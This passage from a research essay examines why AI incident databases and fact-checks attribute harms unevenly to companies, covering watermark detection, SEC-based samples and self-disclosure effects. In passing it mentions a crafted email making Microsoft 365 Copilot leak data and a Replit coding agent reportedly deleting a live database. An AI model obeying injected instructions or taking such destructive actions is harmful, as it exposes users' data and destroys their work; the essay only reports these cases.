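Allmendinger and colleagues offer a larger sample. Of their 9,001 pooled incidents, 2,872 come from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. To study whether companies had warned investors about the risks behind these incidents, they kept only those involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That left 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after them. The top five companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft, account for 76% of these. Amazon has 150 and Apple has 72.

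The 76% is weak evidence of who causes AI harm in general. No SEC-registered company was involved in 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents, and the five companies' share of the whole collection is only about 16%. The SEC requirement also excluded OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Among the excluded companies, TikTok, Anthropic and X have the most incidents after OpenAI.

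The restriction also changes the kinds of harm in the sample. Malicious use makes up 43% of the pooled incidents but 8% of the 1,901, mainly because so many malicious-use cases name no company. AI safety failures and limitations, such as a car that does not brake, rise from 13% to 30%. The smaller sample could therefore understate how often large companies' systems help criminals relative to how often they malfunction.

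These company totals don't count incidents by developer either, because Allmendinger and colleagues assign an incident to its deployer, and to the developer only if they can't identify a deployer. In December 2018, for example, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The incident counts against Amazon as the deployer, while the machine's maker is listed as "unknown".

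Datasets treat suppliers differently. Allmendinger and colleagues normally ignore companies whose models run inside someone else's product. Including these suppliers as a check added 53 incidents, 11 of them through Alphabet and 10 through Meta. The AIID's definition of a developer covers anyone who "supplied" the technology. OpenAI can therefore receive an entry for the failure of a start-up's chatbot if the start-up advertises that it runs on an OpenAI model, but not if the start-up keeps its supplier secret.

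### How a few sources can shape a dataset

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) measured how much their results depended on particular sources. They collected 487 records of failures and security flaws, mostly in AI agents, from 17 kinds of source. Their main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. In 81 of these (24%), someone suffered a real consequence. Most of the others are flaws that researchers demonstrated or reported before anyone came to harm.

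Without the website that supplied the most records, 81 of the remaining 261 records (31%) involved real harm. The 75 records from that website, an independent research site, therefore involved no real harm. Without the ten largest sources, which supplied just over half of the records, the share involving real harm was 40%.

If the people behind such a site concentrate on a few companies' products, those companies can gain dozens of records without having harmed anyone. It is unclear how much this affects any one company, because Kumar and colleagues tested the share of harmful cases, not the company totals. They do warn that "counts track who publishes" and that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible. In responsible disclosure, researchers or vendors report a flaw so that it can be fixed. Only two of the 199 records in the full registry that came from such disclosure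 involved real harm. A company that encourages these reports could have many records in the registry because it finds problems early.

### Fame, sampling and product range

Large companies might top these rankings simply because they are famous, or because of who collected the data. The AIID's early history supports this. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) listed Google, Facebook, Amazon, OpenAI, YouTube and Microsoft among the most reported companies. Heavy use is unlikely to explain OpenAI's place on the list, which came 16 months before it released ChatGPT, when far fewer people used its products. McGregor's explanation is that much of the original data was reported by people at partner organisations of the Partnership on AI, the nonprofit then behind the database. Even so, more than half of the incidents concerned systems from much smaller developers.

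OpenAI's later rise has more to do with ChatGPT. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that incidents associated with OpenAI increased dramatically in 2023, the first full year after the chatbot's release. Greater use would produce such a rise, but ChatGPT also became famous, which made it easier for victims to say which product they had used and gave journalists more reason to write about it. The timing is equally consistent with greater use, fame and traceability.

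News-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, and Atherton and McGregor expect them to overrepresent wealthy countries and spectacular events too. *From Incidents to Insights* adds that almost all the articles people submit to the AIID are in English. If a chatbot popular in Indonesia gave the same dangerous advice as ChatGPT, the AIID would be less likely to include the incident, even if every local newspaper named the chatbot's developer.

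Researchers also tend to test well-known products. One incident in the pooled data names Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft because Stanford researchers tested those companies' speech recognition systems. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. An equally biased system from a smaller company would have no entry if nobody had tested it.

Making many kinds of products also raises a company's incident count. Alphabet's incidents include its Gemini chatbot telling a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. A company that makes only a chatbot could not have caused the search incident.

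The ranking also depends on what counts as one company. McGregor listed Google and YouTube separately, and the AIID now instructs editors not to merge a parent company with its subsidiary. Allmendinger and colleagues assign brands to their owners, so Instagram's incidents count against Meta. Comparing individual products would avoid this problem. The AIID's field for implicated systems makes that possible for newer incidents, but editors do not have to fill it in for older ones.

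Fame, sampling and product range could together explain why the same large companies keep appearing at the top, but they explain the missing names less well. *From Incidents to Insights* examined 48 incidents that editors had tagged with a response. In 29% of them, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, about three times the share in the whole database. Most of the responses came from victims, schools, legislators and others not responsible for the system. The sample is small, but it suggests that lack of public interest is not the only reason developers go unnamed, since some harms receive plenty of attention and still cannot be traced. If a famous company's software made the images in such a case, the company would be left out of the count, as an obscure one would.

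### Whether rankings heed the AIID's warning

Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to avoid "presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates" without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias. They add that a high count may come from a broad product range, a reused class tag, past overtagging or later cleanup. However, the AIID publishes an index of incident counts by company, so anyone can quickly make a ranking.

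The MIT AI Risk Initiative follows this advice only in part. The tracker's main page acknowledges sampling bias, describes the trends as "indicative" and says that systematic validation of the classifications is not yet complete. The page that ranks developers omits these caveats and gives no exposure figures. A reader who goes straight to it could easily conclude that OpenAI is less safe than its rivals, though the page does not say so. The page may predate the October 2026 wording of the AIID's warning, but McGregor had already described the company bias in 2021.

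The research papers are more careful. Kumar and colleagues say that their registry does not support vendor rankings, and *From Incidents to Insights* presents its percentages as a description of the database, not of AI harm in general. Allmendinger and colleagues use their company counts to study what firms tell investors, not to compare product safety. None of these papers divides a company's incident count by how much its products are used, so their counts cannot serve as safety rates under the AIID's own conditions.

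## Watermarks and the naming of image and video generators

Deepfakes are usually hard to trace to a developer, but some generators now hide a mark in the images they make. Fact-checkers most often use SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google introduced in August 2023. By May 2026, according to PPC Land, Google had put it into more than 100 billion images and videos.

### How SynthID and C2PA identify a generator

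Google adds SynthID after a generator has finished an image, so the same system can mark the output of many models. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that Google trains together. The encoder marks an image by changing its pixels slightly, and the decoder gives an image a higher score if the mark seems to be present. During training, Google randomly crops, rotates, compresses and recolours marked images before passing them to the decoder, so it learns to find marks damaged by ordinary sharing. A limit on how much the encoder can alter an image keeps the mark invisible.

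To turn a score into a verdict, Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing it with the scores of images known to have no mark:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images with an equal or higher score) / (1 + number of unmarked images)

Suppose Google has 9,999 unmarked images, and four of them score at least as high as a suspicious picture. Then p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A detector that flags everything at or below 0.001 would flag this picture. It would also wrongly flag up to one unmarked image in 1,000, if the comparison images resemble the ones people upload. A second comparison, with marked images, lets the detector return no result when the evidence is ambiguous.

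Google tested the version it offers to partner companies on 10,000 photographs, with the false-positive rate set at 0.1%. The detector found 99.98% of the marks after 30 kinds of alteration at random strengths, and 99.72% at the harshest strengths. Google chose the alterations, so the detector may do worse in everyday use.

The partner version can also store a 136-bit message, called a payload, in the mark. Gowal and colleagues explain that when several companies use the system, the payload has to distinguish between them. Eight bits are enough to number 256 companies, and the payload has room for 17 copies of that number, so the company could still be identified even if the image lost part of the payload. But the decoder can detect a mark without reading the payload, so a tool could report that an image is marked without reporting whose generator marked it.

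Under C2PA, a metadata standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the generator attaches a record of how it made the file, and the company signs the record cryptographically. The record includes the issuer's name and more detail than a watermark can hold, but it is easy to lose. The social network X, for example, removes it from every image that users upload.

The value of a signature also depends on who signed it. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), a study by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, examined 605 clips bought from 19 commercial video models. Eighteen of the models attached some metadata, but only BytePlus signed its files in a way that let the researchers verify which price tier had produced them. Grok's clips had certificates that no outside authority vouched for. Even a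 valid signature proves only that a trusted company made a claim about the original file.

### Google as the company that fact-checkers could name

In November 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced that anyone could use Google's Gemini app to check whether Google's AI had generated or edited an image. The check did not cover other companies' generators. The fact-checking site Snopes does not recommend relying solely on SynthID, Google's watermark, but uses it in "practically all" of its stories about fake images because it is convenient.

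The British charity Full Fact also names Google often. Its article *Image of masked men carrying axes is not a real photo* concerns a picture that supposedly showed a gang at a Birmingham hospital. Google Lens labelled the picture "Made with Google AI", and a Google spokesperson confirmed the watermark. *Fake pictures of Katie Hopkins in hospital shared online* traces three images of the media personality to Google's tools in the same way, and *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march* does so for a crowd scene.

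These articles identify Google but don't really blame it. None of the three headlines names the company, and the articles are mainly about the false claims. Full Fact's *'Afghanistan earthquake' images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) criticises five news organisations that had published images flagged as Google's. Still, anyone counting the generators named in such articles would add one to Google's total each time.

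A SynthID mark means a participating tool made or edited the image. Someone could create a fake with a generator that adds no mark, then edit it with a Google tool and leave Google's mark on it. If the detector finds nothing, the image may be a real photograph, another company's work or a Google image that has lost its mark.

The effect on a count can be large. Suppose fact-checkers examine 100 fakes. Google's tools made 40, OpenAI's made 30, and an open-source model that adds no mark made the other 30. Detectors find 90% of the marks they are built to recognise:

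| Marks the detectors recognise | Google named | OpenAI named | "Google or a partner" | No company named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's only | 36 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Both companies', told apart | 36 | 27 | 0 | 37 |
| Both companies', not told apart | 0 | 0 | 63 | 37 |

Google made 40% of the fakes, but when the detectors recognise only Google's mark, it accounts for all of those with a named generator. If OpenAI joins and the detectors can tell the two apart, Google's count stays at 36 but its share of the named cases falls to 57%. A joint answer such as "Google or a partner" would spread the blame across the participants, but it could concentrate the blame on Google if journalists shortened it to "Google". The open-source model has no entries in any of the three situations.

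### The McConnell hospital image

On 7 July 2026 an X account posted a picture that appeared to show US Senator Mitch McConnell on life support. McConnell had gone to hospital on 14 June and had made few public appearances since, which made the picture easier to believe. On 8 July, Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the fake.

The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* and eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) both present the case as a success for Google's technology, but neither names the company whose generator made the image.

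That company was apparently OpenAI, which had adopted SynthID two months earlier. *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026), published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, reports that OpenAI's tool found an OpenAI SynthID mark in the picture. Payne and Snopes probably examined the same image, though neither eWeek nor The Next Web gives enough detail to be certain.

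The praise for Google is therefore weaker evidence against a traceability penalty than it first appears. Google was praised for inventing the watermark, whereas OpenAI, which had made its image traceable, was named in a headline about a hoax. Payne does not criticise OpenAI, so the harm to its reputation may have been small, but a generator that did not mark its images would probably not have been named.

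The coverage could also lead to mistaken attribution. A reader who reads that fact-checkers found "Google's SynthID watermark" in a fake could easily conclude that Google's generator made it, and an incident database editor relying on the same articles might record the wrong developer.

Some evidence points the other way. Gizmodo called Google's public checker "actually really useful" in an article about fake photos of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The Next Web noted in its McConnell story that Anthropic does not take part in SynthID, so staying out can bring unfavourable attention too. A company that marks its images and provides a good detector may gain more from the detector than it loses from the marks. OpenAI, which uses Google's watermark, is less likely to get such credit.

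### What changed when other companies adopted SynthID

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 19 May that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API would carry both SynthID and C2PA metadata. OpenAI also released a public tool that checks for both. It added audio in July and extended the work to text in the EU in October, to comply with the EU AI Act. Kakao, ElevenLabs and NVIDIA also adopted SynthID.

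At first, people could use the detectors to tell Google's images from OpenAI's because each company's tool recognised only its own. OpenAI's tool looks for a watermark "originating from OpenAI", and OpenAI warns in its developer guide that a negative result does not rule out another company's model. Google said on its help page in July that Gemini could recognise only content from Google's tools. When eWeek tested a few images, Gemini failed to detect an image from ChatGPT, and OpenAI's tool failed to detect those from Gemini.

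A fact-checker who tried only Gemini on the McConnell image should therefore have found nothing, and one who tried only OpenAI's tool would have missed a Google fake. People probably used Google's detector more, since Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported in May that it was available in the Gemini app, Google Lens, Chrome and two search features. OpenAI's was a separate website. Even if both companies marked every image, fact-checkers might have identified Google's more often because its detector was easier to reach.

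On 7 October Google opened a standalone detector to the public. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as a way to find out whether content came from "Google AI or tools from our industry partners". *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) adds that it will "soon" work on images from Apple's models. It is unclear whether a positive result names the partner, though the payload makes that possible. The answer determines whether the detector belongs in the second or third row of the table above.

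### Errors in detection

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) reports the first independent test of OpenAI's SynthID checker. Ali, at the Alan Turing Institute, collected images made with GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's new image model, that people had posted on X between 21 and 28 April 2026. Ali ran the checker on 200 of these images and on 200 real photographs from Flickr. It found a watermark in 36 of the AI images (18%) and in none of the real photographs.

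The 18% mostly reflects when OpenAI began adding the mark. None of the 145 images posted before 25 April had one. From that day on, the checker found it in 36 of 55, or 65%. Some of the other 19 may have been older images posted late, so 65% probably understates how often the checker finds a mark that is there. X had removed the C2PA metadata from all 200 AI images, so of OpenAI's two signals, only the watermark could identify any of them.

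The test found no errors among 200 real photographs, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.83% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval), or 183 false alarms per 10,000 real photographs. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because people had uploaded the Flickr photographs between 2004 and early 2014, long before today's AI editing tools. A recent phone picture may have gone through such a tool without its owner realising.

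That may be part of what happened in October, when Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the people who posted them denied. Their denials don't prove that no AI tool was used, but Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results were wrong or misleading. Such false alarms are counted against whichever company the detector names.

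Other errors came from the Gemini chatbot. Schenk's *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* describes tests that Lead Stories ran in July 2026 with a real photo, a real video and AI versions of each. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded a file and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then did the same with a second file. Gemini repeated its first answer every time, even when the correct answer for the second file was the opposite. Colleagues reproduced the problem with other files. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and further tests by Lead Stories appeared to confirm this.

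Gemini's attributions depended on the order of the uploads. If a fact-checker started with a Google image, Gemini would attribute every later file in the chat to Google, including real photographs and other companies' fakes. If the first file was real, Gemini would attribute none of the later files to Google. This error could have raised or lowered Google's count.

The Intercept (2026) found a similar problem in January when it used Gemini to check an image that the White House had posted on X. Gemini's first answer was that the image contained markers of Google's AI tools, but its answer in the third test was that Google's AI had not made the image. Kohli and Richardson had explained that Gemini combines the watermark check with "its own reasoning", so the chatbot may have been less consistent than the watermark detector.

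Deliberate tampering is another risk. Indicator mentions websites that claim to remove SynthID, and Gowal and colleagues discuss attackers who might forge a mark to tie a company to an incriminating image. As a defence, they suggest that Google could store a compact fingerprint of each image it generates and accept a mark only if the fingerprint also matches. But storing fingerprints is expensive, and false matches become more common as the collection grows.

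### Fakes without a mark

Fact-checkers have much weaker evidence for content from open-source models and other generators outside the programme. In *Visual Attribution Limits*, a classifier choosing between six video models was right 83.9% of the time on the original files. After the researchers re-encoded the videos, as many websites do, a version of the classifier using the features that survived re-encoding was right 45.3% of the time.

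Ali's data show that detection software could lead people to blame the wrong company. A commercial detector from the company Hive recognised 168 of the 200 GPT-Image-2 pictures as AI-generated and named the correct model as the most likely source for 117 of them. For at least 26, it chose a model from another company, including Google's Gemini for six. Attributing unmarked fakes this way would have blamed Google for images that OpenAI's model had apparently made. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a detector's score may justify a closer look at an image and still be "far too weak for a public accusation".

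Fact-checkers therefore often have to decide whether an image is real without learning who made it. When McConnell's office released a genuine-looking photo on 12 July, some X users claimed it was AI-generated. *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026) reports that several forensic experts consulted for PolitiFact found no evidence of AI generation. A negative SynthID result could not have settled the question, because the picture might have come from a generator that does not add a watermark.

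### How to measure a penalty for image generators

These fact-checks show that a mark can lead to a company being named in a story, but individual cases do not measure a traceability penalty. Measuring one would require a large collection of fact-checked fakes with the generator recorded for each, including the fakes whose generator nobody could identify. 404 Media's *Google Researchers Say AI Now Leading Disinformation Vector* describes an earlier project in which Google researchers and fact-checking organisations measured the rise of AI images in misinformation. Researchers can measure that rise if they know which images are AI-generated, but to compare companies they also need to know which generator made each image.

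OpenAI's adoption of SynthID offers a possible test. The marks first appeared on 25 April 2026, and the public could check for them from 19 May. If fact-checks began to name OpenAI much more often after 19 May, while its share of the fakes stayed the same, traceability would be the likely cause. But GPT-Image-2 had come out only four weeks earlier, so OpenAI's share of the fakes was probably also growing. Researchers could estimate that growth by running one style-based detector on fakes from before and after 19 May. Such a detector is unreliable for a single picture, but it could show a trend if its error rates stayed constant.

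## Press coverage and counts built on companies' own disclosures

Some harms are linked to a developer by the developer's own reports, without a watermark or commit trailer. AI companies search their users' conversations for abuse, test their models for dangerous behaviour and publish some of the results. Journalists and database editors then use these publications as evidence about the companies.

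A company that monitors its systems and publishes the harms it finds raises its own recorded count in three ways. Monitoring raises the detection rate, publishing raises the recording rate, and the identification rate is close to 100% because the company's name is on the report. Suppose two developers' systems each cause 100 harms. The first developer finds 90 of them and publishes them all, so its recorded count is 90. The second publishes nothing. Outsiders notice 50 of its harms, identify the developer in 5, and enter 4 of those in a database, so its recorded count is 4.

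Only part of that gap is a traceability penalty. If outsiders still reported 80% of the cases but could always name the second developer, it would have 40 entries. The remaining difference, 90 to 40, comes from how hard the first developer looks for cases and how much it publishes.

### The self-harm count

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when people in the United States ask for support. They used a language model to search the AIID for matching entries and to estimate how many harms each one represented. They found 12 entries for 2025, representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms, and 2 entries for 2024, representing 2 harms.

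Both entries for 2024 concern individual suicides. The 12 for 2025 are more mixed:

- Six describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts.
- Three report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers.
- One is a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI.
- One is a statement by OpenAI about its users.
- One is an assessment of chatbot personas designed to promote various harms.

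Mengesha and colleagues attribute the enormous increase to the last two.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) puts this at about 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

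That is a count of people in distress worldwide. It doesn't measure how many of them received a harmful reply, and many would have had the same thoughts without ever using a chatbot.

The other entry is probably the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, which draws on a report by the research company Graphika about at least 10,000 harmful chatbots. This figure counts chatbots rather than conversations and includes chatbots that promote eating disorders or sexualise minors, so it doesn't measure what Mengesha and colleagues were asking about either.

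Mengesha and colleagues don't say how much each entry contributed to the range. The round numbers suggest that the language model counted 10,000 harms from the persona entry, anything up to 100,000 from OpenAI's statement, and a couple of dozen from everything else. If so, OpenAI's statement accounts for about 90% of the upper figure and almost none of the lower one. This breakdown is a guess, but the lower figure is certainly too small to include the hundreds of thousands of users mentioned in the AIID's summary of the statement.

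Individual cases increased much less. The AIID had two in 2024 and six in 2025. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of the rise from 2 to more than 10,000 therefore came from the publication of two documents.

The AI Incident Database recorded a disclosure by OpenAI as an incident. The entry, *Incident 1253*, names OpenAI as both developer and deployer and lists ChatGPT users among those allegedly harmed. It dates the incident to the day OpenAI published its post and lists the post as OpenAI's response. OpenAI had estimated how many users showed signs of distress, while the entry's title refers to "Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions".

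Besides OpenAI's post, the entry lists a WIRED report that some users had been hospitalized or had died after long conversations with ChatGPT, a New York Times investigation, and a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general. Editors might have created an entry about ChatGPT and mental health without the post, but only OpenAI could have supplied the estimate of how many users were affected.

Incident 1253 adds one to OpenAI's total if a researcher ranks developers by number of entries, just as a single dangerous answer would, but it could outweigh every individual case in the database if the ranking is by number of harms.

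Google, whose Gemini is the second most used chatbot, had not released a comparable figure by May 2026. ChatGPT's share of chatbot users had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025. If suicidal users were equally common on every chatbot, rival products would have had two for every three on ChatGPT. The OpenAI entry has no counterpart for those rivals, and there can't be one unless someone with access to their conversations publishes an estimate.

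### A failure rate taken from a hard test

Mengesha and colleagues didn't rely on the AIID range for their main estimate. They calculated that chatbots had responded badly in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These figures cover every company's chatbots, but they too depend on OpenAI's disclosures:

1. Start with ChatGPT's weekly users, take the 18% who live in the United States, and scale up by OpenAI's share of traffic to include other chatbots. This gives about 34 million people in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
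2. Take 0.15% of them, OpenAI's figure for users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Added up over the year, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. Multiply by the share of bad responses, which Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's test results: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The third step probably makes the totals much too high. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it had selected as likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If ChatGPT failed in 60% of the hard conversations but only 6% of ordinary ones, the 2024 total would be 240,000, not 2.4 million. The trend is more reliable than the totals, provided the test overstates every model's failures to about the same degree.

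The same problem could affect any company that publishes demanding tests. A developer that tests its model on the hardest cases will report a higher failure rate than one that uses easy cases, even if the models are equally safe. Anyone who treats both rates as estimates of everyday harm will rank the developer with the harder tests as less safe.

Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's rates to the whole industry, so this calculation did not single out the company. The estimate would be the same whether other companies' chatbots were better or worse than ChatGPT.

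The 0.15% is also uncertain. OpenAI explains that a system sensitive enough to find most of these rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million are planning suicide, and a detector finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of the other users, or about 700 people. The company would report a rate of 0.15% when the true rate was 0.10%, and nearly half of the people flagged would not be planning suicide.

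### Bans and abuse reports as a measure of harm

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines four series to measure the growth of AI incidents: AIID entries, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The company figures include banned accounts, moderation decisions and reports of child sexual abuse material. According to the study, these figures reflect each company's investment in detection and mix harms that may have occurred with harms the companies prevented. For example, a company might ban an account after a fraud has succeeded or before anyone loses money.

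The combined index rose to 3.77 times its 2023 level by 2025, but to only 2.54 times without OpenAI's disclosures. Only OpenAI and Anthropic contribute disclosures to the index. A company that publishes nothing cannot raise it this way, however much abuse takes place on its systems.

A policy change can also look like a surge in abuse. In 2024 OpenAI decided to end a feature that made shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable, and removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. The study left them out, but a researcher who used the published total would have included them.

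Dividing the counts by use helps only partly. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number per message fell by about an eighth. The true rate of harm may have fallen further if OpenAI got better at detecting abuse, or by about the same amount if its detection barely changed. Determining which happened would require a separate measure of how much abuse OpenAI misses.

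### Child-protection reports by company

The same problem is much larger in reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse material. US companies have to notify its CyberTipline when they become aware of such material on their services. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports that year, 1.5 million of them linked to generative AI. Amazon AI Services filed more than 1.1 million of those 1.5 million.

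Amazon had scanned training data for its models and reported apparent matches with known abuse images, but a reader could easily conclude that its AI products were responsible for most of the abuse. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying that it knew of no case in which its models had generated such material. Amazon also said it had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches, which produced a high percentage of false positives.

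The size of the AI problem in 2025 therefore depends on which reports are included:

| Reports to NCMEC in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports with a link to generative AI | 1.5 million |
| Excluding Amazon's scans of training data | about 400,000 |
| Offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse material | more than 182,000 |

Subtracting Amazon's reports gives the middle figure. It is consistent with the total of more than 400,000 in EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), which cites the child-safety institute Childlight. That total doesn't appear to include Amazon's scans.

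Amazon filed the most reports because of its scanning. Those reports are not evidence that its products caused the most abuse, or any abuse. They also don't prove that Amazon's scanning was the most thorough in the industry, since a loose threshold can produce a huge number of reports without finding many more real images.

Some of Amazon's training data came from the public web, which other developers also use. Suppose three developers collect the same web data, containing 1,000 known abuse images. The first scans with a loose threshold and files 10,000 reports, covering all 1,000 images and 9,000 harmless files. The second uses a stricter threshold and files 900 reports, all correct. The third doesn't scan and files none. A ranking by number of reports would make the third developer look safest, although it is the only one that trains its model on all 1,000 images.

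Figures for the first half of 2025 allow a slightly better comparison. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* gives a total of 485,000 AI-related reports, including 380,000 from Amazon and about 75,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI therefore filed about 71% of the 105,000 reports that did not come from Amazon.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, OpenAI received between about 60% and 75% of visits to the leading generative AI sites in 2024 and 2025, so its share of the reports is roughly in line with its popularity. The comparison is crude, because some of the other reports may have come from image generators or social networks, and because web visits are a poor guide to how many people try to misuse a product. OpenAI also says in its child-safety report for those months that it may file several reports about the same user or content. Still, the figures are not strong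 evidence that ChatGPT attracts more abuse than its size would suggest.

NCMEC's other figures show how much a count can change when companies report more. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, which NCMEC attributes to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that required companies to report trafficking for the first time. NCMEC believes it is now getting a more realistic picture of a crime that was already widespread. More than 2,000 companies are registered to submit reports, but just over 300 did so in 2025. The others may have had nothing to report or may not have looked.

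A company with a high count may be filing reports that are of little use. NCMEC listed Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies and xAI among the companies for which more than half of the reports lacked the information needed to work out where an offence took place. According to Pfefferkorn, NCMEC said that Amazon's reports included neither the suspect file nor its hash, a digital fingerprint that could have identified it. Investigators could therefore do little with the enormous number of reports Amazon sent. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon AI Services and xAI improved significantly in early 2026.

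### From a disclosure to a headline

Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explains how the public came to misunderstand Amazon's reports. NCMEC's form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for new AI-generated images, for written requests for such images, for real images users had uploaded to a chatbot, and for known images in training data. NCMEC could not tell these apart unless the company added an explanation.

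In July 2025 The New York Times published the total of 485,000 reports under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Other news outlets described a massive spike, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that none of the 380,000 reports Amazon had contributed to the total involved AI-generated material, which meant that at least 78% of the total had been wrongly counted as AI-generated.

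At least one outlet repeated the mistake after the correction. MediaPost reported that Amazon had found the material in its training data and removed it before training, but the same article described the 485,000 reports as being about "AI-generated child sexual abuse material". It also suggested that the discovery might make brands doubt that the major commercial models were "safe" or "clean". A developer that never searched its training data would not have received this coverage.

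NCMEC's comments added to the attention on Amazon. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the company's volume of reports "really an outlier" in the Bloomberg article, which The Star also ran as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). That accurately described the reports, but a reader who didn't know how the other developers searched their data could conclude that Amazon's data was unusually bad.

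Coverage of OpenAI's mental-health figures was more accurate. Dawn's headline gave the number of people who showed suicidal intent on ChatGPT, and WIRED's attributed its figure to OpenAI and said that users "may" be showing signs of a manic or psychotic crisis. Neither headline blamed ChatGPT for users' condition. But both focused on how many people were affected, whereas OpenAI's post opened by reporting a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses.

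These headlines show that disclosure can attract unwelcome attention, but they don't measure a penalty. To measure one, a researcher would need a sample of articles about the same problem at several companies, only some of which had published their own figures. If ChatGPT appeared in most headlines about suicidal chatbot users, that could be because OpenAI published an estimate, because ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot, or because its users' families sued. Comparing headlines from the weeks before and after 27 October 2025 would help separate the first explanation from the other two. The evidence for the first would be stronger if another company later published a similar figure and journalists then began to name that company too.

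### Safety tests in incident counts

Three of the 12 AIID entries on self-harm describe safety tests in which a tester obtained a dangerous answer. Harm to a person was not the reason these entries were selected. Adding them to the six individual cases raises the count from six to nine.

Kumar and colleagues separate demonstrations from real harm in their registry of AI agent failures. In one record, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database. In another, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The paper about the Copilot flaw called it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues classed it as a demonstration because there was no evidence that any customer had lost data.

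Of the 487 records, 285 are research demonstrations or responsible disclosures, and only 5 of these (2%) involved real harm. The other 202 describe attacks or failures in ordinary use, and 179 of these (89%) involved real harm.

Suppose one developer has 2 harmful failures on record, plus 20 flaws found by researchers it invited to test its product. Its rival has 10 harmful failures and doesn't allow testing. A count of all records makes the first developer look worse, 22 to 10, even though its rival had five times as many harmful failures. Leaving the test findings out of a count of harm corrects this, although they are still useful evidence of what could go wrong.

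### Choosing the timing and the framing

A company that publishes its own bad news has an advantage over one that journalists expose, because it can decide when to publish, which figures to include and what to compare them with. OpenAI released its mental-health estimates with news of an improved model, and mentioned that more than 170 clinicians had helped with the research. It gave the share of users in distress, but not the number of harmful replies they received. Many of its results were percentage reductions, and Mengesha and colleagues complain that this made it hard to work out how often the models had failed.

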